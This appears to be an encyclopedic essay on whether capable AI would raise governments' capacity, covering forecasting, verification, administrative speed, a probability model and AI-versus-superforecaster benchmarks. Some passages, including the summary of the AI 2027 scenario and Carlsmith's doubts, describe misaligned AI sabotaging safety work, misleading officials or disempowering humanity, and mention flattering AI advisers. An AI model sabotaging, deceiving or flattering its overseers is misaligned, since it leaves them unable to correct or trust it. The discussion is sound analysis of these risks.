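# AI-augmented state capacity: whether capable AI would strengthen governance

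## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI-augmented state capacity is the extra ability to govern that a government gains from using artificial intelligence in its own work. A health ministry might use AI to forecast demand for hospital beds, a regulator to read comments on a proposed rule, and a customs service to identify suspicious shipments. Large government departments have used computers since the 1950s, and much of this continues that practice. But the idea also matters to the debate over the dangers of advanced AI, because many people in that debate believe both that AI will soon be very capable and that governments will be too slow or inept to manage it.

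Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a mild form of the pairing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its political systems are mature enough to wield it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work, could bring change faster than social and political institutions can adapt.

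The pessimism is usually about the speed of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents a thought experiment in which the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Research speeds up, but people think no faster and institutions keep their old schedules.

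*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives some idea of how people combine the two beliefs. It describes a forecasting project in April and May 2023 in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical argued for eight weeks. Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100 (medians of 88 and 90 per cent). They disagreed about how adequately society would respond to the dangers and about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the project can't show how common the combination is. It does suggest that people's estimates of the risk depend on how well they expect society to respond, as well as on what they expect AI to do.

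Believing that AI will be very capable weakens the case for expecting inept government, though it doesn't refute it. AI that can design weapons or run a hacking campaign can also do a great deal of desk work, and much of government is desk work. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that politicians, bureaucrats and voters do cognitive work, which is where AI makes the largest difference. So the more capable one expects AI to be, the less one should assume that the governments dealing with it will perform like today's.

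### What state capacity is

State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do and get it done. Political scientists use the term in many ways, but Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, found a common core in the state's ability to implement its goals or policies. They divide it into raising revenue, using force, and administration, which includes skilled officials, technical competence, record keeping, monitoring and coordination. Most of the hopes for AI concern administration. Research on local government also examines abilities close to finding out what is happening and getting things done. *State capacity*, a post on Broadstreet, a blog about historical political economy, describes studies of whether officials can gather information, detect non-compliance and enforce decisions.

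Hanson and Sigman distinguish a government's capacity from its willingness to act and from the merit of its goals, though the everyday word "competence" covers all three. A government may have inspectors and decide not to send them, and anyone who measures capacity by results will mistake that choice for an inability. These distinctions limit the argument, because AI can plausibly help a government that is unable to act, but it is much less obvious how it would help one that understands a danger and leaves it alone under pressure from voters or rivals. With AI, a government with bad goals will also get better at pursuing them. People who are pessimistic about politics therefore have less reason to change their minds than people who are pessimistic about understaffed agencies.

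Governance means making and enforcing rules and agreements, by governments or between them. Uplift is the improvement in what a person or organisation can do with AI's help. The term often refers to the help a chatbot would give someone trying to build a bomb, but AI can also give uplift to officials, such as an export-licensing officer.

### Five channels

AI could improve what governments know, most directly through forecasting. Margetts (2022), in *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, observes that governments are not known for foresight, and gives the pandemic as an example. Models of the spread of COVID-19 might have helped direct ventilators, nurses and drugs to the areas that were about to need them. AI could also help governments monitor what people and firms are doing now. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office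 that administers export controls, which could use systems that check compliance automatically. An office that can examine only some shipments by hand might then examine all of them. This use of AI predates chatbots. Margetts describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission trained a model on past company filings to identify firms that might be manipulating their reported earnings.

Policy analysts inform government decisions by collecting evidence, working out what it implies and setting out the options. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does an analyst's job by splitting it among several sub-agents. One reviews licensing regulations, another checks the case law, and a third contacts outside parties for missing data. A human administrator then approves or rejects the merged recommendation. Current tools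 can do parts of this. According to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can help to collect, interpret and synthesise material and to draft text, and drafting is perhaps what they currently do best. That is useful, but a fluent draft can still recommend a poor decision.

Verification is checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Its main value is that it makes some agreements possible. Two states may both want a limit on some weapon but refuse to sign because neither trusts the other and neither will let foreign inspectors see its secrets. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak what it sees.

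The fifth channel is administrative speed. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) describes a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. AI could clearly shorten the reading and drafting, but the overall saving depends on how much of the three years they took. If they take up a share *p* of a procedure's time and AI makes them *s* times faster, the whole procedure takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. If *p* is one third, even instant reading and drafting leaves two years of hearings, negotiation and legal review. Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion makes a similar point about decisions in general. AI advisers might help a lot, but human thought and institutional calendars would still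 limit the pace.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

None of this shows that governments would cope, because AI also changes the problems they have to handle. Demand on government is the number, speed and difficulty of those problems at a given time. Capable AI could raise demand by enabling new weapons and new forms of cyberattack. It could also increase the volume of work. Bullock and colleagues expect that billions of AI agents acting for their users could make society harder for the state to understand, and could overwhelm institutions that can't scale up their work. Forethought adds that the extra administrative burden might leave agencies with less time for the dangers of AI itself.

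It helps, then, to separate two claims. The weak claim is that AI raises state capacity. The strong claim is that AI raises state capacity by more than it raises the demand on government. If *C* stands for capacity and *D* for demand, the weak claim is that *C* goes up, and the strong claim is that *C*/*D* goes up. Take an invented benefits office that receives 1,000 applications a month and decides 1,000. AI lets its staff decide 2,000. Meanwhile applicants and fraudsters, with AI of their own, send in 3,000. The weak claim is true of this office, and its backlog grows by 1,000 cases a month. (Real governments don't have a single unit for *C* and *D*, so the ratio is only a way of keeping the two apart.)

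The weak claim is fairly easy to believe, but the argument depends on the strong one. Stating the argument as a negative correlation between capable AI and incompetent government makes the reason clearer. Suppose a person lists the futures they think possible and sorts them by how capable AI becomes. A negative correlation means that governments in the futures with more capable AI are generally less incompetent. The list may well still include futures with very capable AI and hopeless government, but they make up a smaller share of it than they would if the two were unrelated.

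Whether the correlation holds depends on what "incompetent" means. The weak claim is enough if it means failing at today's workload. But risk depends on how well governments handle the problems they will actually face in that future, and if "incompetent" means failing at those, the correlation requires the strong claim. The correlation could also be reversed. Very fast progress leaves agencies less time to buy, test and learn the tools, so governments might be furthest behind in the futures with the most capable AI.

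### Advocates and doubters

Most people who have made versions of this argument say only that AI could strengthen governance. Forethought thinks advanced AI could lead to enlightened and competent government, but that the US government is on course to miss this opportunity. Bullock, in a short article for ARI, a US advocacy group, writes that AGI "might radically improve state capacity", but warns that bad actors will outpace a government that moves too slowly, while one that moves too fast with too few safeguards risks enabling surveillance. In their longer paper, Bullock, Hammond and Krier use the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies exist in a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong to resist, and warn that AI could push a country out on either side.

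Caputo gives the most developed version of the argument for one area of government. Expert agencies can handle technical problems, but their expertise makes them hard for courts, legislatures and the public to oversee. The law therefore requires agencies to keep records and give reasons, and these requirements have accumulated until they slow the agencies' work. Caputo hopes AI will reduce both the delay and the difficulty of oversight, by helping agencies get through claims and comments and by helping overseers question the resulting decisions at much lower cost. Caputo thinks current systems could support the basic arrangement, given testing and legal safeguards.

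The doubters mostly accept that AI can do the tasks but question whether this makes a government more capable. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, raised the oldest objection on behalf of sceptics, that politics is about power and better understanding won't stop people from using power against each other. A different worry is that governments lose capacity as officials hand decisions to AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models human capacity as the ability of institutions to contest and change what an AI system recommends. That ability shrinks as officials delegate a larger share of decisions, and shrinks further through disuse. Once it falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it means spending money on people when spending it on AI looks like better value. In simulations over 40 years, standard remedies delay the collapse but don't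 prevent it. The erosion is an assumption of the model, so the simulations show where it would lead but not how large it is.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that the stable criteria and repeatable checks that make AI-assisted decisions easier to oversee also give later officeholders something to study and probe from inside the state. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares countries over time and finds that more digital administration goes with fewer publicly recorded AI incidents, but that the incidents that do become public are no smaller. The paper interprets this as a sign that failures may become less visible, and presents the analysis as a check on whether that mechanism is plausible. If this interpretation is right, a fall in recorded failures is weak evidence that government has improved.

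### What would decide it

The argument also depends on whether governments would adopt the tools in time. A tool that works may still change nothing. Bullock and colleagues cite an evaluation of a fraud-detection system that correctly flagged fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

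The other question is whether the argument is symmetric with worries about misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do serious harm or to take power illegitimately. Anyone who fears that AI will make criminals much more capable needs a reason to think it won't do the same for the police. There may be good reasons. Criminals don't go through procurement, and if attack is easier than defence, equal gains could still leave everyone less safe. An advocate who expects AI to make the police much more capable must likewise explain why criminals wouldn't gain as much, and the police can also misuse AI themselves.

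The evidence is stronger on some of these questions than on others. Theory can show under what assumptions the two beliefs conflict. Tests against human experts measure how well AI does tasks that have been written down and can be graded. Trials with officials come closer to the real job, since they show whether the people who would use a tool do better with it. A deployed system proves that at least one agency got it working, though agencies can choose to some extent which systems they publicize. There is little to observe yet on verification, and engineering studies can only establish whether a method would work if rival states agreed to it. Adoption records show how widely AI has spread, but not how much better agencies work as a result. Caputo cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses in US federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". Case reports are the best source on how things go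 wrong inside a particular office, but they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen.

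## When belief in capable AI should raise confidence in government

Expecting very capable AI is a reason to expect better government only if four other things are true. The tools must be useful and reliable enough for official work, they must arrive before the problems they would help with, governments must adopt them, and officials must use them for public ends. Someone can be sure of the first and still expect governments to do badly, because the probabilities of the four conditions multiply.

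### A chain of four conditions

Each condition's probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For example, the probability of adoption is the chance that governments adopt AI tools that already work and have arrived early enough, which may well be higher than the chance that they adopt AI tools in general. Multiplying the four conditional probabilities gives *q*, the probability that all four conditions hold.

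Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments would mishandle some serious danger with probability 0.7 without capable AI. Capable AI places more demands on government, partly by helping attackers, raising the probability to 0.8 if governments get no help from AI. Help that works lowers it by 0.3, to 0.5. If *q* is the probability that governments get help that works, the probability of failure in a world with capable AI is 0.8 − 0.3*q*.

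An observer might give the tools a 0.8 chance of being good enough, a 0.5 chance of arriving in time, a 0.4 chance of adoption and a 0.7 chance of use for public ends. Although none of these figures is especially gloomy, the probability that all four conditions hold is only 0.112. The probability of failure is then about 0.77, above the baseline of 0.7, so for this observer capable AI is a reason to be less confident in government. If each condition instead has a probability of 0.9, all four hold with probability 0.656, and the probability of failure falls to about 0.60, below the baseline.

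The net effect changes sign at *q* = 1/3, where 0.3*q* equals the 0.1 that capable AI adds to the risk. With four equally likely conditions, *q* reaches this value when each has a probability of about 0.76.

| Illustrative assumption | Chain holds | Governments fail |
|---|---|---|
| No capable AI | – | 0.70 |
| Capable AI, no help | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditions at 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.77 |
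| The same, with adoption certain | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| All four at 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| All four at 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.60 |

The threshold is the added risk divided by the help, so it depends heavily on one's view of demand. If capable AI raised unaided failure to 0.9, the chain would need a two-in-three chance of holding, and four conditions that each had a 0.9 chance of holding would fall just short. This is the strong claim again, that AI adds more capacity than demand, but with the added capacity discounted for the chance that it never materialises.

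### Which beliefs fit together

On these numbers, a person can consistently expect both very capable AI and worse government if they put the chance of all four conditions holding below one in three, and they should be able to say which conditions they doubt. It would be inconsistent to expect all four to hold without becoming more confident in government. It would also be inconsistent to judge AI weapons by forecasts of what AI will do in five years and AI tools for officials by the chatbots of five years ago, since both estimates concern the same future.

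Optimists can also err, by judging that the tools will probably be good and treating the other three conditions (timing, adoption and use) as settled. They then put the probability of the whole chain at 0.8 and the probability of failure at 0.56. That is well below 0.77, and the whole difference comes from assuming those three conditions hold.

For the observer at 0.77, no single improvement, such as faster procurement or better models, is enough. Even if adoption were certain, the probability of failure would still be 0.72, and certainty about any other condition would lower it less. Raising both timing and adoption to 0.9 would be enough, bringing the chain to 0.45 and the probability of failure to 0.66.

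The model is crude. An agency that only partly adopts a tool may still get some of the benefit. And if the last condition fails and officials use AI for bad ends, the public may be worse off than if those officials had no AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can abuse this kind of calculation to make almost anything look unlikely, by splitting it into stages and multiplying the probabilities. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74 per cent.

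Yudkowsky finds three errors in such estimates, all of which could affect the chain. First, people often fail to condition each probability on the earlier steps. If reliable tools came well ahead of the problems, officials would have had time to watch them work, so an adoption figure taken straight from today's record is probably too low. Second, people forget alternative routes. A software company that uses AI to repair its own code leaves the state with fewer attacks to handle, even if no ministry buys anything. If four independent routes each had a 0.112 chance of delivering the full help, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.38, just above the threshold. (Real routes share budgets and politicians, so they aren't independent.) Third, people tend to choose middling probabilities, so the result depends on how many conditions they list. Four conditions at 0.8 each give 0.41, but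 splitting each into two, again at 0.8, gives 0.17.

The estimates Yudkowsky criticised included Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Kaufman has a point, since multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. But here the corrections mostly raise confidence in government, and someone who arrives at 0.112 should check whether they have made them.

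### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

Timing is the easiest condition to overlook. In Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that many problems besides alignment can't be left until superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment has to come first, because if it fails, humanity loses control and the other problems no longer matter, and if it succeeds, aligned superintelligence can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster.

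Some problems will arise too early for capable AI to help with them. AI might be able to distort public debate before it can help anyone govern AI that does this. A group could perhaps seize a country with AI of intermediate ability and would then control the more capable systems that came afterwards, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power.

Other opportunities expire. States are currently setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the power. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance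 of all of it, and so agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign, so better analysis wouldn't help.

Institutions also take years to build, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Treaties take time to negotiate, and terms of office last for years. Leaders who remain in charge will decide partly based on what they already know, and they may not learn fast enough once change has accelerated.

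Even when AI could help, it may not reach the officials who need it. Procurement rules or worries about confidential data could keep them from using the best models at a critical moment. Officials might also distrust the advice, or follow only the parts they like. Leaders can already get better advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology instead. Leaders with those preferences would easily accept an AI adviser that flatters them.

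A single figure for timing, like the 0.5 above, is therefore rather misleading. Help might come in time for one problem and years too late for another, and the problems it comes too late for could include seizures of power that can't be reversed. But the order of events isn't fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that societies can sometimes postpone a problem, for example by agreeing not to send probes to settle other star systems until there has been time to think about how to govern settlement. They can also try to get the tools sooner.

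### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes the timing problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which then helps them further. In the safety loop, people use AI that is already safe to get better at developing the next level of AI safely, tracking and forecasting the risks, and holding development back when safety requires it. Those improvements let them use more capable AI safely, which helps them improve further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

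Carlsmith writes about how to keep control of AI, and he doubts that safety work should concentrate on the general quality of institutions. But governments would have to do much of the risk assessment and most of the restraining, so the loops are directly relevant to state capacity. They also suggest that AI could help governments gradually. A government that used this year's models to understand next year's risks would be better prepared for them, even if it never received one decisive tool.

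The best time to do this is what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AI is capable enough to improve the three abilities radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The sweet spot may not exist, because AI might become dangerous as soon as it becomes useful. Developers might also pass through it too quickly for it to matter, or people might reach it and fail to get useful work out of the models.

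Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate AI research well before it can do much for safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect a similar lag in government. They think AI will speed up research most where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Testing a new way of running an inspectorate is slow, because it takes staff, a legal basis and a year or two of cases to find out whether it works.

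A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that developers differ in their capabilities and in what they can safely use, and that survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned such complications elsewhere and preferred a simpler picture. The complication is hard for governments to ignore, because a state with an excellent safety loop could still suffer from what a careless developer in another country builds.

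That makes restraint important, and AI may be least helpful there. In a later essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, calls restraint an especially political problem because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He says large amounts of AI labour would plausibly help less with restraint than with technical alignment research. But he thinks political will could change dramatically once AI has started to transform people's lives. AI could also change what is feasible, for instance by making an agreement easier to monitor.

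His example of a race between two countries shows where that could matter. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the country expects its rival to rush, it can lower the risk from 60 to 50 per cent by getting there first, but if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. So both may be willing to wait if each trusts the other to wait, and any tool that increased that trust would also give the rest of government time to catch up. The example assumes that both sides see the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't may rush whatever the other does.

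Delaying superintelligence also has drawbacks. Carlsmith assumes that each year carries a 0.1 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects) from causes other than AI, and a 0.75 per cent risk of death for the average person. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay must cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks delay could quite easily achieve this reduction each year for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The case for delay weakens if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime, for example because existing AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improve.

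### Bringing useful tools forward

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt are more hopeful about the timing problem in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Carlsmith regards as close to his own view. They argue that people can change the order in which AI applications arrive. The market will build most valuable tools eventually, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades, but investors leave gaps and take time to fill them. Deliberate effort might bring forward a profitable or fashionable tool by a few weeks or months, and a tool that few customers would pay for by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months may be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the dangerous one it counters, such as a screening system before the means to synthesise a new pandemic virus.

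Developers can improve a model at a particular task by collecting specialised data and defining tests for it, since models tend to improve at whatever developers can measure. They can also build software that helps a general model do a specific job. AI companies and governments can reserve computing power for useful applications. Sometimes the obstacle has little to do with AI, and a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a trusted brand might help more than a better model.

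A small speed-up matters more when a tool and the problem it addresses are likely to arrive close together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before its problem to a year after. It then has a 50% chance of arriving first, and speeding it up by six months raises that to 75%. If the range were ten years either way, the same speed-up would raise the chance only to 52.5%. Rapid progress brings events closer together, which makes small speed-ups more useful.

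Adoption lag also matters more when progress is rapid. In the two-year case, if an agency needs six months to put the tool into service, the chance of having it in use before the problem arrives drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If the agency needs a year, the chance is zero. Cutting six months from procurement raises the chance here exactly as much as building the tool six months earlier. Speed alone still leaves failure likely in the earlier pessimistic example. Raising its timing condition from 0.5 to 0.75, with the other conditions unchanged, brings the probability of the full chain to 0.168 and the probability of failure to 0.75.

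Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, concede that efforts to speed up particular AI applications may achieve less than they seem to. A subsidised project might displace one that the market would have paid for. Later automation might make the work very easy to repeat, or a change of technology might make it useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation systems. They favour work that the market neglects, or that would stay useful after a change of models, such as good datasets. They also take seriously the worry that speeding up applications would speed up AI in general. They think negotiation tools are too far from core AI research to have much effect on it, but that automating research in one field could well spill over into others.

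They prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, partly because it is easier to do alone. A team can build a forecasting tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas a firm that gives up a dangerous product may leave the market to a competitor. This argument is persuasive for building tools but much less so for government, because no outside team can adopt a tool for a ministry or decide how the ministry will use it. Their proposal could help a great deal with the first two conditions, but the last two would still depend on people who are hard to rush.

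Some policy proposals try to address both sides at once. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on an economics blog, recommends measures that would be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous. These include helping the government understand and respond to automated AI research, speeding up the defensive use of AI, and developing verification technology before any agreement exists. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Starting the technical work early makes sense given the lags MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, since a treaty that had to wait for both the politics and the technology could easily come too late.

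### When the conditions fail together

The bad tools considered so far are only missed opportunities. A misaligned tool could be much worse, because it could break several conditions at once. Carlsmith gives three main reasons for doubt about using AI to make AI safer. People may be unable to judge whether a model has done the work well. Power-seeking AI systems might sabotage safety work while doing other work properly. And any AI that could help a great deal might also be able to disempower humanity, so people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely use it.

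AI 2027, a fictional scenario from 2025, describes how this could happen. A single misaligned system does an AI company's research, runs its cybersecurity and designs its own successor. Researchers notice warning signs, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The race encourages them to rely on it when doing so is most dangerous. Fiction can't show that this is likely, but it can illustrate how adopting a tool can do harm, a possibility that the worked example leaves out.

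Good conditional estimates already account for correlation between the conditions, so correlation isn't the main problem. Suppose 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 were instead separate estimates for the four conditions. If the conditions were independent, the probability that all four hold would be 0.112. If they tended to hold or fail together, it could be as high as 0.4.

Let *m* be the probability that the tools are misaligned and governments rely on them anyway, and suppose governments then fail with probability 0.95. Take the optimist who otherwise puts all four conditions at 0.9 and failure at 0.60. If *m* is 0.1, overall failure is about 0.64, still below 0.7. The advantage disappears when *m* reaches about 0.28. So someone can worry about misalignment and still think that capable AI would, on balance, help governments, though on these numbers not if they think undetected misalignment is close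 to an even bet.

Tools can also fail together without any misalignment. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance of one forecaster. That is 85 per cent when *r* is 0.77 and 47 per cent when it is 0.2. A ministry that consulted all three models as a safeguard would therefore get much less protection than it might expect.

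These numbers probably overstate the contrast with humans. The models, which include GPT-4o, are old, and the human range comes from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because everyone who thinks an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens. Jo (2026) argues more generally, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that how alike models look depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one compares. Spiro also found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to the people forecasting on Metaculus, though the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Those people were better forecasters than the models, and busy officials might defer to a model more readily.

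Relying on one accurate system can do harm even without a dramatic failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a model of hiring to show that, under fairly natural assumptions, the average quality of employers' decisions can fall when they all use the same algorithm, even though it is more accurate in each case. A good candidate whom the algorithm ranks too low gets no second chance elsewhere. Grant-making agencies that all ranked proposals with the same model might have the same problem.

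Adoption could also interfere with restraint. In a comment on Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*, a reader argues that a government that depends on AI may become reluctant to restrict it, because restrictions would hurt the government's own work. This is far from certain, since governments depend on ordinary software without exempting its makers from regulation. Where it did happen, meeting the third condition would make it harder to gain time to meet the second.

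Misalignment threatens the argument more when the job requires a more capable system. Some people think AI will stay unhelpful or unsafe for this purpose until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith attributes a strong version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, who would want to enhance human intelligence first. Anyone who agrees can consistently expect both very capable AI and overwhelmed governments, because on this view the first condition fails just when the tools become powerful. Carlsmith thinks the useful level of capability may differ from task to task, and that coordination might need less capable AI than alignment research does. The same is surely true of much desk work. Sorting public comments on an air-quality rule doesn't take a system that could overpower anyone, and officials can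 check a sample by hand. They would find it much harder to check advice on whether to halt a dangerous AI project, and a misaligned system would have the most to gain from misleading them on that kind of decision.

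## Forecasting and policy advice: tests against human experts

Some policy advice is hard to check, but much of it rests on forecasts, which anyone can check once events have settled them. Researchers have compared AI forecasts with those of the best human forecasters, and by the summer of 2026 the leading systems were about as accurate on ordinary questions. How much that would help a government depends on how officials use the forecasts. Carl Shulman describes in detail how they might do so in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours.

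### A pandemic with better advisers

Shulman imagines how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone if officials had had AI advisers they could trust. He starts years before the outbreak, when specialists already expected another pandemic and many, after SARS and MERS, thought a coronavirus was a likely cause. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. Even a 1 per cent yearly chance of such a loss would justify spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent it, which is roughly the sum he has in mind. Some of that money would have gone on sensors and surveillance networks that could detect a new pathogen as the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

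Local officials may have played down the early reports to protect their careers. In Shulman's scenario, the leaders in Beijing have AI that pieces together scattered reports and estimates how much an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. The local officials also have AI advisers, and can safely pass on bad news because they are following advice that makes clear what the country needs.

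In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own COVID-19 test and kept others from testing, so for a time nobody could track the spread properly. A president with a credible forecast of the epidemic, and of its effect on the next election, would have had a strong reason to overrule the agency.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before their trials had finished, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks at least ten times as much extra spending would have been worth it. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Officials hesitated partly because they feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that didn't work. If an AI with a well-known record of accuracy had publicly recommended the purchase, refusing would have been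 more embarrassing than buying.

Shulman's adviser would also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. It could have predicted likely delays, such as disputes over which version of the virus to use, or a committee breaking for the weekend and deciding three days later than it could have.

AI helps in this story by giving officials better knowledge and by protecting them from blame when they follow credible advice. The importance of each varies by stage. Speeding up challenge trials depends mostly on knowledge, because someone has to find the obstacles. The officials in Wuhan may have known enough but been afraid to act. On preparedness, specialists had been giving the warning for years, but governments hadn't spent the money. A more accurate forecast would have changed little there unless politicians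 also found it easier to believe or more dangerous to ignore.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tests measure knowledge. Most of them take their human standard from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, summarised in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts and found that they did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people, whom he called superforecasters, who did much better.

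The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some evidence on how superforecasters, who are generalists, compare with specialists. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

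The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance, and eight of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each that doesn't adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. Claiming certainty about all ten would have scored a worse 0.20. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

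ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison, turns Brier scores into an index. It adjusts the score for question difficulty, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. Perfect forecasts get 100, and answering 50 per cent to every question gets 50. Harford reported in October 2026 that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from perfect, since a forecaster would also get it by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each of a list of events that all happened.

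### Results against expert forecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

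ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflict, and takes "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or compete to forecast them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* considers market questions the better test of judgement, because they often concern one-off events. In July a system from the firm Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions, the first time AI had done so. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before giving the final forecast.

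The statistical test behind the announcement gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these tests found a statistically significant difference, but that does not show that the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters.

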